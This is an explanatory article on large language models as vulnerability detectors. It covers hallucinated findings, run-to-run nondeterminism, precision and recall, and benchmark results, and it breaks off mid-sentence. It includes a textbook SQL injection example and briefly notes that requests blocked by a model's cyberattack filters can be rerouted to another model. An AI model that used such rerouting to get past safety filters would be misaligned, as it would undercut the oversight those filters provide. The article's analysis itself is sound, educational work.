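# Hallucination and nondeterminism in vulnerability detection with large language models

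## How does a language model look for vulnerabilities, and what counts as a mistake?

Vulnerability detection is the search for software defects that an attacker could exploit. People have long done it by reading code, attacking running systems, and using programs that check source code against fixed rules. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of this work. They take in source code and describe in prose what is wrong with it and why. Their reports have two well-known weaknesses. Some contain false statements about the code, which researchers call hallucination. The reports can also vary because the same model, given the same code and instructions, may find different flaws from one run to the next, which is called nondeterminism. How much either weakness matters depends on the model's task and on what counts as an error.

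### Vulnerabilities, bugs and two catalogues

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to break a security property of the software, for example to read other people's data or to knock a service offline. A defect without that consequence is only a bug. The textbook case is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the trouble starts when a program glues a user's text into a query:

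```python
name = request.args["name"]        # source: text from a web visitor
query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user
         + "' AND item = '" + name + "'")
db.execute(query)                  # sink: the database runs the text
```

A visitor who types `lamp` gets a list of her own lamps, but if she types `lamp' OR 'a'='a`, she closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's items. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard reference entry on this weakness, works through nearly the same case and a more damaging one in which the visitor's text empties the table.

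The source is where untrusted data enters, and the sink is where it can do harm. A sanitizer check is code between them that makes the data safe. In this example, `if not name.isalnum(): abort(400)` would work, because letters and digits cannot close a quotation mark, but it would also reject a search for "O'Reilly". MITRE uses the same surname to show the limits of input checks, and favours parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command. If `name` could only come from a fixed list inside the program, "O'Reilly" would still break the query, but this would be a bug rather than a vulnerability, because no attacker could exploit it.

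MITRE's entry belongs to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of weakness. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list assigns numbers to individual vulnerabilities in particular products. The US standards agency NIST (2022) explains that these numbers let two parties be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. A model's finding typically includes a CWE type, but it gets a CVE number only if an authorised organisation, often the software's own supplier, decides that a vulnerability exists. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern that decision.

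### Three ways of putting a model to work

Static analysis, often called SAST when used for security, checks code by rules without running it. It is older than language models and remains the usual comparison. CodeQL, for example, treats a program as a database and queries it for paths from sources to sinks. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, note that people have to write the rules by hand and that the tools struggle with whatever the rules do not cover. Language models are used at three points.

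**Labelling one function.** The model gets a single function and labels it vulnerable or not vulnerable. Researchers like this set-up because it is easy to score. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested general-purpose models that were current in May 2026 this way and found that they labelled functions vulnerable far too often. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60% of all samples, Claude Opus 4.7 about 65%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash about 69%. The paper's other figures suggest that only around half of the samples were vulnerable.

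Some of that comes from the task itself. If the check on `name` sits in another function that runs earlier, nobody can tell from the snippet alone whether the code is safe, and a model that has to answer anyway will guess. Li and colleagues raise the same problem with function-level detectors, and add that the missing context makes hallucination and inconsistent reasoning more likely.

**Reviewing alerts.** A static analyser runs first, and the model then sorts its alerts into real and false. *Beyond regex* (Krispin and Ziv, 2026), which describes Red Hat's system for this task, states that more than 80% of static-analysis results can be false positives. Many can have the same cause. In the study by Li and colleagues, CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings about possibly null pointers in the multimedia program gpac. Of these, 4,827 arose because the programmers had, by convention, not checked the results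 of functions that never return null. CodeQL's rule flags every such case, although a person recognises the convention after a few alerts.

GitHub's Security Lab splits alert review into small tasks. The model collects facts about an alert, with a file and line number for each, and then checks for common causes of false alerts: a custom sanitizer that CodeQL does not recognise, a source that no outsider can reach in practice, or dangerous-looking data that the program uses harmlessly. It then writes a report, and a final step discards any report with missing or inconsistent details, which the team regards as frequent signs of hallucination. Working mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, the team found about 30 real vulnerabilities. *SastBench* (2026) is a benchmark for the same task, in which the model receives a whole codebase and a list of suspicious places and must classify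 each as a true or false positive. Alert review does not cover flaws that raised no alert.

**Searching a repository as an agent.** An agent is a model that works in a loop, reading files and running tools before it answers. It gets the whole codebase and a broad instruction, and it chooses where to look. Li and colleagues gave this job to Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, which opened source files and searched for function names that looked relevant. Commercial products add more structure. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a service that works from a threat model of the repository (roughly, who might attack it and where they could get in), scans the code commit by commit, and tries to validate likely vulnerabilities in an isolated environment before reporting them.

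GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, written when the Security Lab moved from alert review to open-ended search, names hallucination and extra false positives as the main challenge of giving the model more freedom, because strict instructions were part of why alert review had worked.

Many systems combine these approaches. In IRIS, a research tool described by Li and colleagues, a model labels the sources and sinks, CodeQL searches for paths between them, and the model then re-examines what CodeQL found.

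### Counting the errors

For any piece of code there are four possible outcomes:

| | Code is vulnerable | Code is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reports it** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Model does not** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four ratios built from these counts do most of the work in the literature:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of findings that are correct.
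- False discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP), the share of findings that are wrong, or one minus precision.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real vulnerabilities that the model found. Its other names are sensitivity and true positive rate.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of the *safe code* that the model wrongly flagged.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is close to useless for judging vulnerability detectors. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives the example of a test set of 100 samples with one vulnerability, where a detector that calls everything safe scores 99%.

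Precision and recall can differ widely. In *3.5x more true positives* (2026), a benchmark by Semgrep, which sells a rival product, Claude Opus 4.8 with a carefully tuned prompt had a precision of 71% and a recall of 12.6%. Most of the vulnerabilities it reported were real, but it missed about seven in eight. Many papers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Opus 4.8's F1 score is 21%, which on its own does not show whether precision or recall was low.

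The system in *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026), which combines the verdicts of several agents on each piece of code, errs the other way, toward false alarms. It missed 18 of 100 vulnerable samples, at a precision of 48.8%. A version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task missed about 19, at a precision of 63.9%. The agents caught roughly one more vulnerability per hundred but raised nearly twice as many false alarms for each correct finding. The paper defends this tradeoff on the grounds that a missed vulnerability may end in a breach, while a false alarm takes only an engineer's time. That is reasonable as long as engineers have time to check the false alarms. They do on a test set with plenty of vulnerable samples, but may not on a real codebase, where nearly all of the code is safe.

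Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, and a model with a recall of 80%. It finds 16 of the 20 and misses 4. What else lands in the report depends on how often the model flags one of the 9,980 safe functions:

| False positive rate | True findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16 | about 1,500 | 1% |
| 2% | 16 | about 200 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 16 | about 10 | 62% |

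Even with a false positive rate of 2%, 93% of the findings are wrong. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* found rates from 15% to 46% among frontier models, so the 15% in the top row is realistic. For half of the findings to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.16%.

In general, with a share *b* of vulnerable functions (the base rate), recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

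precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

When *b* is tiny, *F* has to be tinier still. The formula also explains why good results in the laboratory can collapse in practice. On a test set of 5,000 vulnerable and 5,000 safe functions, the model with the 2% rate would produce 4,000 true findings and 100 false ones, a precision of 98%. The model is the same in both cases, and only the mix of code has changed. (Real codebases are messier than this, of course. Much of their safe code is trivial, and a model may flag it less often than the safe samples in a benchmark.)

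An agent that searches a repository does not judge every function, so there is no obvious count of true negatives, and studies of agents tend to report the false discovery rate, which does not require one. Li and colleagues ran their tools on 24 open-source projects and modules. They estimated a false discovery rate of 9% on C and C++ code and 32% on Java for Codex with GPT-5.4, compared with 74% and 82% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Codex's figures deserve some caution because they rest on only 22 warnings per language and Codex did the labelling, including for its own findings, although the researchers checked 621 labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

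### "False positive rate" often means something else

Industry reports regularly call the false discovery rate the "false positive rate". Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports a "14% true positive rate" and an "86% false positive rate" for Claude Code running Sonnet 4. Of its 330 findings, 46 were correct, so 14% is the precision and 86% is the false discovery rate. Calculating a true positive rate in the ordinary sense requires knowing how many vulnerabilities the agent missed, which the article says Semgrep could not measure.

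Mixing up the two gives absurd results. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, scores scanners by the true positive rate (the share of real vulnerabilities flagged) minus the false positive rate (the share of safe code flagged), so random guessing gets zero. Putting 14% and 86% into that formula gives Claude Code a score of minus 72, far worse than random guessing. Semgrep's data don't support that conclusion, because an agent that flags 284 harmless places in more than 800,000 lines of code has left nearly all of the safe code unflagged.

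This mislabeling continued after 2025. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary to its public record of vulnerabilities found by Claude, defines "true positive rate" as the share of reviewed findings that outside security firms confirmed, which is precision. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positive rates "on detections" fell by more than half, which presumably also refers to a share of the detections. It is safest to interpret each rate by its denominator rather than its label.

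### Three standards for a true finding

All these ratios depend on deciding which findings are correct, and there are at least three standards for that. A finding can count as correct if the defect it describes exists in the code, if an attacker can reach that defect and gain something from it, or if the software's maintainers accept it as a vulnerability.

The query from the beginning could also appear in a maintenance script that only the database administrator can run. The script would still have the defect, because it pastes raw text into a query, but no outsider could reach it, and the administrator already has full access to the data. The maintainers may well close the report without changing anything. Whether the finding counts as a success or a false positive depends on the standard used to judge it.

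Anthropic uses the first, because the outside firms give their verdict long before any maintainer does. Its "true positive rate" includes findings that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the flaw lies outside the project's threat model or in code that is not typically reachable. The CVE Program is stricter and tells its numbering organisations not to count behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability. By that rule, the maintenance script has a bug but not a vulnerability. The rules also give more weight to a supplier's confirmation than to its denial. Others should agree when a supplier says that a vulnerability exists, but whoever asked for the number can open a dispute if the supplier denies it. An organisation that cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should assign the number anyway, so a CVE number does not prove that everyone thinks the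 flaw is real.

The share of findings counted as correct can change considerably with the standard used to judge them. Semgrep's researchers looked at reports of insecure direct object references, a flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Many of the reports looked correct on reading, but the researchers had to test most of them to be certain, and the share that proved correct was much lower.

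Benchmarks often compare findings with a list of known vulnerabilities instead of deciding independently what counts as a mistake. The security company Snyk (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on small JavaScript projects and compared the results with the output of its own static analyser. In one project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that was missing from the analyser's output, so Snyk's scoring counted it as unmatched. Snyk then checked the code, found user-supplied text pasted into a database command, and concluded that the models were probably right and its own product had a gap.

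### Hallucination, misjudgment and nondeterminism

Hallucination is one cause of false positives. A model hallucinates when it states as fact something that the code, the output of a tool or the record does not support. If the `isalnum` check is in place, a model that writes "`name` reaches the query without any check" has hallucinated. A model that mentions the check but wrongly concludes that an attacker could get past it with letters and digits has made an ordinary misjudgment. A reviewer can catch the hallucination by looking at a line of code, but has to reason about what the line does to catch the misjudgment. Hallucination can also hide a real flaw, when a model invents a check.

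In practice, the line between hallucination and overstatement is not always sharp. Another of Snyk's projects contains a function named `dbQuery` that prints the query to a log and returns an empty list, with no database involved. All 25 runs reported SQL injection. A report stating that the database executes the query was a hallucination, while one that identified the function as a dummy and warned about injection if it were later connected to a database only overstated the problem. Both are scored as false positives.

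Those 25 runs also show why nondeterminism needs separate treatment. Nondeterminism is variation across a series of answers, and measuring it doesn't show whether any one answer is correct. The models (versions of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) were wrong in all 25 runs, and an engineer who took agreement between runs as a sign of truth would have trusted them. Answers varied much more elsewhere in the same benchmark, where half of the findings that did not match Snyk's list appeared in only one run out of five.

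A model can also find a given vulnerability in only some of its runs. Semgrep mentions an experiment by Sean Heelan, a security researcher, in which a reasoning model reported a real vulnerability in 8% of its attempts, so a single run would most likely have missed it.

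## Why does the same model give different answers about the same code?

A language model writes its report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software called a sampler then turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, and adds it to the text the model uses for the next step. A different pick early in a report can therefore change everything after it.

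### Sampling and temperature

Some of the variation is deliberate. The sampler picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much of a chance the less likely tokens get. Suppose a model has read the SQL query with `name` pasted into it and is about to give its verdict. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only two tokens are possible, "vulnerable" with a score of 2 and "safe" with a score of 1. At temperature *T*, with exp as the exponential function,

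P(vulnerable) = exp(2/*T*) / (exp(2/*T*) + exp(1/*T*)).

| Temperature | P(vulnerable) | P(safe) | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The scores are the same in every row. A lower temperature only makes the software pick the higher-scoring token more often, whether or not it is the right one. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

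A real report is hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and the scores for the verdict depend on all the text before it. If a token picked early on leads the model to write that the check on `name` looks incomplete, "vulnerable" will probably score higher at the end than if the model had written that the check was strict.

The random numbers come from a generator with a starting value called the seed, and in principle the same seed reproduces the same picks. However, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes reproducing output with a fixed seed as a best effort with no guarantee, and Cohere, another model provider, warns that updates to a model may invalidate the seed.

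Setting the temperature to zero, once the standard advice for getting repeatable output, no longer works on many current models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error for any temperature other than the default, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can do the same. Google (2026) deprecated the setting in July. Gemini 3.6 Flash still accepts a temperature but ignores it, according to the blog post *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*. This is easier to miss than an error because a scanner that requests temperature zero still gets normal-looking answers.

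### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even where the setting works, the same prompt can produce different text because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Language models often use a much coarser format, BF16, to save memory and time. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again, so both small numbers are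 lost. In the more precise FP32 format, both orders give the same result.

Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of calculations between runs of the same program to the graphics processor (GPU), which does many calculations in parallel, in an order that depends on how it schedules them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) quotes this common explanation and rejects it as incomplete. As a counterexample, it gives a short program that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and gets exactly the same bits each time. The operations a model uses to produce text almost never depend on which part of the chip finishes first.

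The batch does change between runs. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level GPU programs, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the request is alone, two processing units share the work by computing (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If three other requests arrive with it, there is enough work to give each unit whole rows, and the same sum becomes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The other users' requests have therefore changed the rounding in the first user's answer, although no information has passed between the users.

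Rounding usually has no visible effect. At temperature zero, it changes the output only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one system configuration. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that word.

Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are true, but the model then continued from different words. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Llama model and found that answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common, position by position,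 after the first mismatch.

Models that reason at length are more likely to diverge between runs, because longer answers give them more chances to do so. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one of the reasoning models, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, although each problem in a set that small counts for more than 3 points. On a larger mathematics set, over 90% of the same model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

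The final answer changes less often than the wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server and found different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. None of these experiments involved security review, so they do not provide a rate for vulnerability findings. The same mechanism should still apply, mainly to code for which the model scores "safe" and "vulnerable" about equally.

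### What identical output costs

Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman texts came out identical. But a job that took 26 seconds with standard settings took 55 seconds with these kernels, or 42 with an improved kernel. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have since added deterministic modes built on the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's mode.

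Deterministic modes can slow a busy server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens a second. When just one of them needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens a second. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then recomputes each stretch in a batch of fixed size and releases only the tokens that match. After a mismatch, it resumes from the last matching token. More than half of the requests never had a mismatch, and requests that don't need deterministic output skip the check.

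CoRun keeps most of the fast kernels and holds the batch shape constant instead. It processes each prompt alone and pads the batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while generating answers. Zhao and colleagues measured one step of text generation at 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun.

By November 2026, the slowdown from making models deterministic had shrunk considerably further. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels already give the same result at any batch size, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels as the load changes. Detent fixes the few values that control the switching. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. Two developers also report small slowdowns for systems they designed to be deterministic.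 *EigenAI* (2026) puts the extra delay at about 1.8%, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, reports "minimal performance overhead". These figures can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different models, machines and workloads, but they show that determinism no longer has to halve a server's speed.

Controlling batch size isn't enough, because servers also cut long prompts into chunks, reuse stored results from earlier requests and guess several tokens ahead, and each of these can alter the arithmetic (*Vosti*, 2026). The type of GPU matters too. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven test multiplications with identical inputs on three kinds of Nvidia GPU. With Nvidia's standard library, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs, even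 in FP32. All seven did when the team used its own kernels, which fix the order of every addition.

### Agents turn small differences into different searches

An agent that searches a repository can read different code on each run, whereas a model that labels a single function sees the same code every time. The agent chooses what to read based on what it has read so far, so changing one word in a search command can bring up a different file, whose contents then affect the next command.

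Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions in a run, and on a rerun each has a 1% chance of changing if the earlier ones have not. The chance that all 200 stay the same is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so about 87% of reruns would differ somewhere. Even at 0.1% per decision, about 18% would.

Many of these differences are harmless, as when an agent opens two files in the opposite order but still reads both. But agents rarely read everything in a large codebase. *LLM Security Automation Isn’t a Drop-In Scanner Yet*, an article on coding agents as security reviewers, describes their view of the code as "partial and path-dependent". It also notes that the software around the model trims the accumulated text, so the order of reading can affect which text the agent still has when it writes its report.

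In the shop with the lamps, the agent might start one run by searching for `execute(`, which leads straight to the query. It might start another with the login code, notice something odd about how it stores passwords, and spend the rest of the run on that. If the agent opens the file with the query in 60% of its runs and recognises the injection every time it sees it, it will report the vulnerability in only 60% of runs, and all of that variation will come from the search.

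When a model uses tools, deterministic inference helps make its answers repeatable only if the tools are deterministic too. The model issues the same first command each time, but if the command returns files in a different order, or a test times out on a slow machine, the model's input changes and it may choose different next steps.

### Changes that the user does not see

Sometimes the answers differ because the model or its instructions have changed without the user noticing. Strictly, this is not nondeterminism, but an engineer who runs the same command in March and in October can't easily tell the difference.

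The model behind a name can change. On October 8, 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Since then, a scanner requesting 3.5 Flash at temperature zero has received answers from 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature setting. Some names are designed to point to different models over time, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, which switched models in January and again in May.

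Default settings also differ between models. Thinking, the reasoning a model does before it answers, is off by default in Claude Opus 4.8 and on by default in Opus 5. Opus 5 also has filters that can block requests related to cyberattacks, and Anthropic lets customers automatically rerun these blocked requests on another model, such as Opus 4.8. A team that turns this on may get one file reviewed by Opus 5 and the next by Opus 4.8.

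An agent's tools can also change while its model stays the same. Since October 7, 2026, agents on Anthropic's managed service have been able to fetch a web page only if its address has already appeared in certain places, such as a user's message or a search result. An address found in a source file does not count, so an agent that used to follow a link in a code comment to a security advisory now gets an error. Google's Antigravity agent, which previously relied on shell commands to search files and code, gained dedicated tools for this in September.

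Even the date can affect the answers of Llama 3.2 models, because their standard template inserts it into the instructions. Cooper and colleagues found that when a test ran past midnight, the date change alone made the answers to as many as 37.6% of the prompts differ between GPUs, in a comparison that otherwise showed no differences. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure anything else.

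### What deterministic inference would and would not fix

Deterministic inference lets an auditor replay a scan and get the same report, given the same model, prompt, code and tool output. It also lets a developer testing a new prompt know that any change in the findings came from the prompt. CoRun ties the random numbers to each request, so a fixed seed gives the same text at any temperature. But its guarantee holds only for the same weights, hardware and software, and a customer of a hosted model has to rely on the provider to keep all three the same.

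Making a model deterministic does not make it more accurate. If the model in Sean Heelan's experiment, which had an 8% success rate, ran deterministically with one fixed seed, an engineer could ask it the same question a hundred times and get the same answer each time, probably a wrong one. The engineer would also no longer see that the model's answer was unstable, and asking again would be pointless without a new seed.

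Determinism also doesn't keep answers stable when the input changes slightly. Adding a comment or renaming a variable changes the model's input tokens, just as the date did in the Llama template, and this shifts the scores. If "safe" and "vulnerable" had nearly equal scores, the verdict can flip even though the program behaves the same. A rule that follows data from source to sink would normally give the same result after such an edit. Because developers edit their code often, deterministic inference is more useful for reproducing an old scan than for comparing it with a new one.

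## How much do findings change between runs and between models?

Scanning the same code twice with the same model usually produces two different lists of findings. In two studies from 2026, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the real vulnerabilities that the same model found across two to four runs combined. Unconfirmed findings often varied more between runs, and lists from different models sometimes had almost nothing in common. Many of the figures come from companies that sell security products, and their conclusions tend to favour those products.

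### An early test with older models

Semgrep's September 2025 test is now dated because it used Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini. Semgrep ran both agents on 11 open-source Python web applications, and its researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand. Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities with 14% precision, and Codex found 21 with 18% precision.

Semgrep ran the same search for insecure direct object references three times on three of the applications and got a different list each time. In one application, the runs returned 3, 6 and 11 findings. Reviewers had confirmed all ten of Claude Code's object-reference findings for that application in the main test, so the run that returned 3 must have missed at least seven real flaws. Semgrep suspects that agents lose track of details in very long inputs, and that function names and file paths disappear when the software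 around the model summarises earlier work to save space.

Findings that appear in some scans but not others also cause problems in companies' vulnerability tracking systems. Many of these systems treat a flaw as fixed once it drops out of the latest scan. When a later scan reports it again, the developers get a second ticket for the same problem.

### Ten small projects, five runs each

Snyk published a more systematic test, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, in June 2026. Snyk tested three Claude models at different effort settings, five configurations in all, on ten small JavaScript applications. Each configuration scanned each application five times, for a total of 250 runs. Snyk compared the results with the 44 findings that its own static analyser reports in the same applications.

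When a model's finding matched one of those 44, it usually came back. Of 158 matched findings, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings outside the reference set, only 22 appeared in all five, and 80 appeared in just one. (If two configurations reported the same thing, it counts twice.)

| Configuration | Findings outside the reference set | In one run only | In all five runs | Matched findings in all five runs |
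|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium effort | 5 | 0 | 3 | 25 of 25 |
| Opus 4.6, high effort | 6 | 1 | 3 | 25 of 26 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 36 | 17 | 6 | 26 of 35 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 60 | 37 | 5 | 29 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 54 | 25 | 5 | 29 of 36 |

Nearly all the unstable findings came from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The two Opus 4.6 configurations contributed 11 of the 161 findings, and only one of those 11 was a one-off.

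One-off findings make up a smaller share of what an engineer would see in any one report than the figure of 80 out of 161 suggests, because a finding that recurs in every run appears five times as often as a one-off. Across all runs, the 161 findings appeared 355 times, and one-offs accounted for 80 of those appearances, or 23%.

Snyk's own product supplied the reference set, so some findings outside it may be correct. Two SQL injection reports came back in all 25 runs, one of them probably real and the other about the dummy database function. Together they could account for 10 of the 22 findings that appeared every time.

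Snyk also matched reference findings loosely, giving a model credit if it named the same type of vulnerability, whatever the file or line. A model could report path traversal (a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder) in one place on the first run and in another on the second, and get credit both times. For findings outside the reference set, the file and line also had to match, so the same complaint one line lower counted as a new finding. This difference in the rules probably explains part of the gap between 134 of 158 and 22 of 161.

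The applications are tiny. The one closest to a real product has fewer than 400 lines of JavaScript in its main files, so an agent can easily read all of it on every run. Opus 4.6 at high effort gave perfectly stable results across five runs on that application, but it missed every path traversal in the reference set each time.

### Steady totals, changing findings

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) instead tested six models on real code from four WordPress plugins, the largest with about 350,000 lines of PHP. Each plugin contained a known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Each model searched each plugin three times with each of five prompts, producing 360 reports in total. For each of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt, a model counted as consistent if it found the known vulnerability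 in all three runs or in none.

No model was consistent throughout. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 95%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 85%, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model MiniMax M2.5 at 75%, and two open Qwen models at 50% each. These figures make the models look better than they are, because failing every time counts as consistent, and no model found the flaw in one plugin, Responsive Lightbox, in 90 attempts. Without that plugin, Gemini was consistent in 14 of 15 combinations (93%), Opus 4.6 in 10 (67%) and the Qwen models in 5 each (33%).

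The total number of detections can stay the same between runs even when individual answers change. Qwen 3.5 found the known vulnerability in 7 of 20 combinations in each of three runs, but its answer changed between runs in half of the combinations.

The study tracked only the four known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how stable the rest of the models' more than 1,600 findings were. The researchers also had to spread the work over several weeks because of limits on their cheap subscriptions. A provider may have changed a model or its settings in that time, so some of the variation may not be nondeterminism in the strict sense.

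Findings also varied between runs in *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, a test by Contrast Security, which sells software for monitoring and protecting running applications. The company's researchers ran a basic scanner built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on 50,000 lines of Java. Only 6 of the roughly 35 distinct findings (17%) appeared in all three runs, and about half appeared in only one, even though the totals were similar at 45, 47 and 47. With a Claude Opus model, the totals varied more, from 28 to 36, and 7 of roughly 28 distinct findings (25%) appeared every time. Two of the Opus runs also reported different numbers of critical vulnerabilities.

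### Real vulnerabilities come and go too

The variation would matter less if only false findings were unstable. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested this by counting only vulnerabilities that survived several rounds of review. They merged reports that described the same flaw in different words. They ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on one production codebase, whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time.

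As a measure of overlap, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of findings in both runs by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the model. If two runs find 80 vulnerabilities each, they share about 73 at an index of 0.83 and about 41 at 0.35. An average run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two runs combined. A third run might well have added more, so these percentages probably overstate how complete a single run is.

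*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could rediscover 95 published vulnerabilities. The researchers work for AISLE, another seller of AI-based detection, which credits the 95 discoveries to its own systems. Each model had four attempts at each vulnerability with a generated briefing about the code and four without. A separate model judged whether a finding described the right flaw. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability at all, it did so in only one, two or three of its four attempts.

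That percentage leaves out the vulnerabilities a model never found. With those included, based on the paper's other totals, a model found the vulnerability in all four runs in about 20% of cases, missed it in all four in 47% and had mixed results in 33%. By the standard that Neef and colleagues used, the models were consistent in about 67% of cases, and in most of those they missed the vulnerability every time.

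The benchmark gave these models the files containing the flaw, whereas an agent searching a repository has to find them. Most of the instability must therefore have arisen while the models were reading and judging the code, rather than from opening the wrong files. *HoF-Bench* tested no frontier models, so stronger ones may well be steadier.

### Why one benchmark makes detection look so unstable

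Three of the same researchers ran many more repetitions for a workshop paper, *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Simecek, Cadek and Buran, 2026). They tested 50 models ten times on each of 50 CVEs, 25,000 trials in all. For the model that did best in a single pass, the expected number of CVEs found per pass was 26.7 of the 50.

The researchers deliberately picked CVEs that models detected on some runs and missed on others, so that figure is not the recall of a good model on ordinary code, and the instability in the paper is not typical. Suppose a model always finds 700 out of 1,000 vulnerabilities, never finds 200, and has a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining 100. Its recall is about 75%, and two runs will disagree on roughly 50 vulnerabilities, or 5%. If a benchmark contains only the 100 unstable ones, the same model has a recall of about 50%, and two runs will disagree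 on about half of them.

The selection makes sense for studying the pattern of hits and misses, which was the purpose of the paper. The results were more spread out than they would be if runs were independent and a model's chance of detecting a CVE depended only on how strong the model is and how hard the CVE is. Two model–CVE pairs for which strength and difficulty predict a 50% chance can actually have chances of 20% and 80%.

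The paper describes the extra spread with a parameter κ (kappa), which it estimates at about 6.8. A smaller κ means more spread. If κ has the same definition as in *HoF-Bench*, the chance of missing a CVE in all ten runs, given a predicted detection rate *p*, is the product of

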